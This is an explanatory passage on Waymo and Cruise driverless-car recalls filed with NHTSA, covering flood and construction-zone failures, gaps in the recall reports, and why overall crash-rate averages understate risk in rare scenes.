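On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 64 km/h. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but still drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping, which is a planning fault. On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars may drive if flooding is likely, using weather controls and map changes. In May it was still working on a permanent remedy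 for the 3,791 recalled vehicles.

In six events on two days in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a motorway ramp and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the events to the software failing to recognise the zone, giving more weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. An alarm for unfamiliar road layouts could plausibly have helped with the first problem, which is a perception fault. It would fix the second, a planning fault, only if the planning software gave the alarm enough weight.

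Waymo restricted motorway driving and resumed it on 25 June with new software. The cars now recognise roadworks better and slow down when they detect that they *may* be in a construction zone. Of the remedies in these recalls, slowing down comes closest to a sensible use of an uncertain warning. A false alarm delays the car but doesn't stop it in fast traffic, although driving well below the speed of other vehicles is also risky.

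### What the recall reports leave out

In all eight recall reports from Cruise and Waymo, the fields for the cause of the defect and for any warning that might precede it are blank or marked "not reported". Readers can often tell which step failed from descriptions elsewhere in the forms, but these include no OOD scores or thresholds. None of the reports mentions a novelty detector, so they can't show whether either company runs one, let alone how often it catches unusual scenes or raises false alarms. NHTSA has asked Tesla for counts of this kind for its poor-visibility software, but the answers may remain confidential.

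Like the Tesla investigation, these records start from failures, so they are good evidence of how unusual scenes lead to mistakes but not of how often this happens.

### The argument from overall crash rates

Waymo has publicly responded to these recalls by citing its overall record. When it announced the school-bus recall, it said that its cars have one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers do, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the company also claims 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes. After the recall over gates and chains, a spokesperson cited tens of millions of driverless miles and more than 250,000 paid trips a week, according to FOX Business' *Waymo recalls 1,200 driverless vehicles for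 software update*.

These are the company's own figures, but the argument behind them is serious. People want fewer injuries, whether the scene is unusual or ordinary. A novelty detector that prevented one collision in a flood but caused three rear-end collisions by braking for shadows would make the roads less safe. Cruise once had to recall its software because unexpected braking could lead a driver following closely to hit the car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* describes cases in which the software responded wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. Human drivers also make the mistakes for which regulators criticise Waymo. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same school bus.

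The weakness of an average is that common scenes dominate it. If scene $s$ makes up a share $p_s$ of all driving and has a crash rate $r_s$, the overall rate is

$$R=\sum_s p_s r_s$$

Suppose human drivers would have had 500 injury crashes over some distance, one of them on a flooded road, and a driverless fleet has 100 over the same distance, five of them on flooded roads. The fleet has 80% fewer crashes overall but is five times as dangerous in floods. Preventing all five flood crashes would raise the overall reduction only from 80% to 81%, so the overall figure barely reflects the flood problem.

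Some dangerous behaviour doesn't affect the average injury rate. Waymo's 12 citations for passing school buses, for example, involved no collisions. But even if each pass had a 22% chance of hitting a child, 12 passes would end without a collision about one time in twenty. The true risk is surely far lower, but 12 passes are too few to show that.

A large fleet also encounters rare scenes regularly. At 250,000 trips a week, something that happens on one trip in a million comes up about once a month. Because the cars share their software, they can repeat a mistake quickly, as they did with the towed pickup and the construction zones. The shared software also lets a company correct the mistake in every car within days or weeks, which no one can do for human drivers.

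Overall crash rates are the right measure of whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. To judge how the fleet handles unusual scenes, a regulator would need the number of encounters as well as the number of failures, such as how many stopped school buses Waymo cars encountered for each one they passed. Cameras on the buses already record vehicles that pass illegally. Also counting the vehicles that stop would give failure rates for driverless cars and human drivers at the same bus stops.
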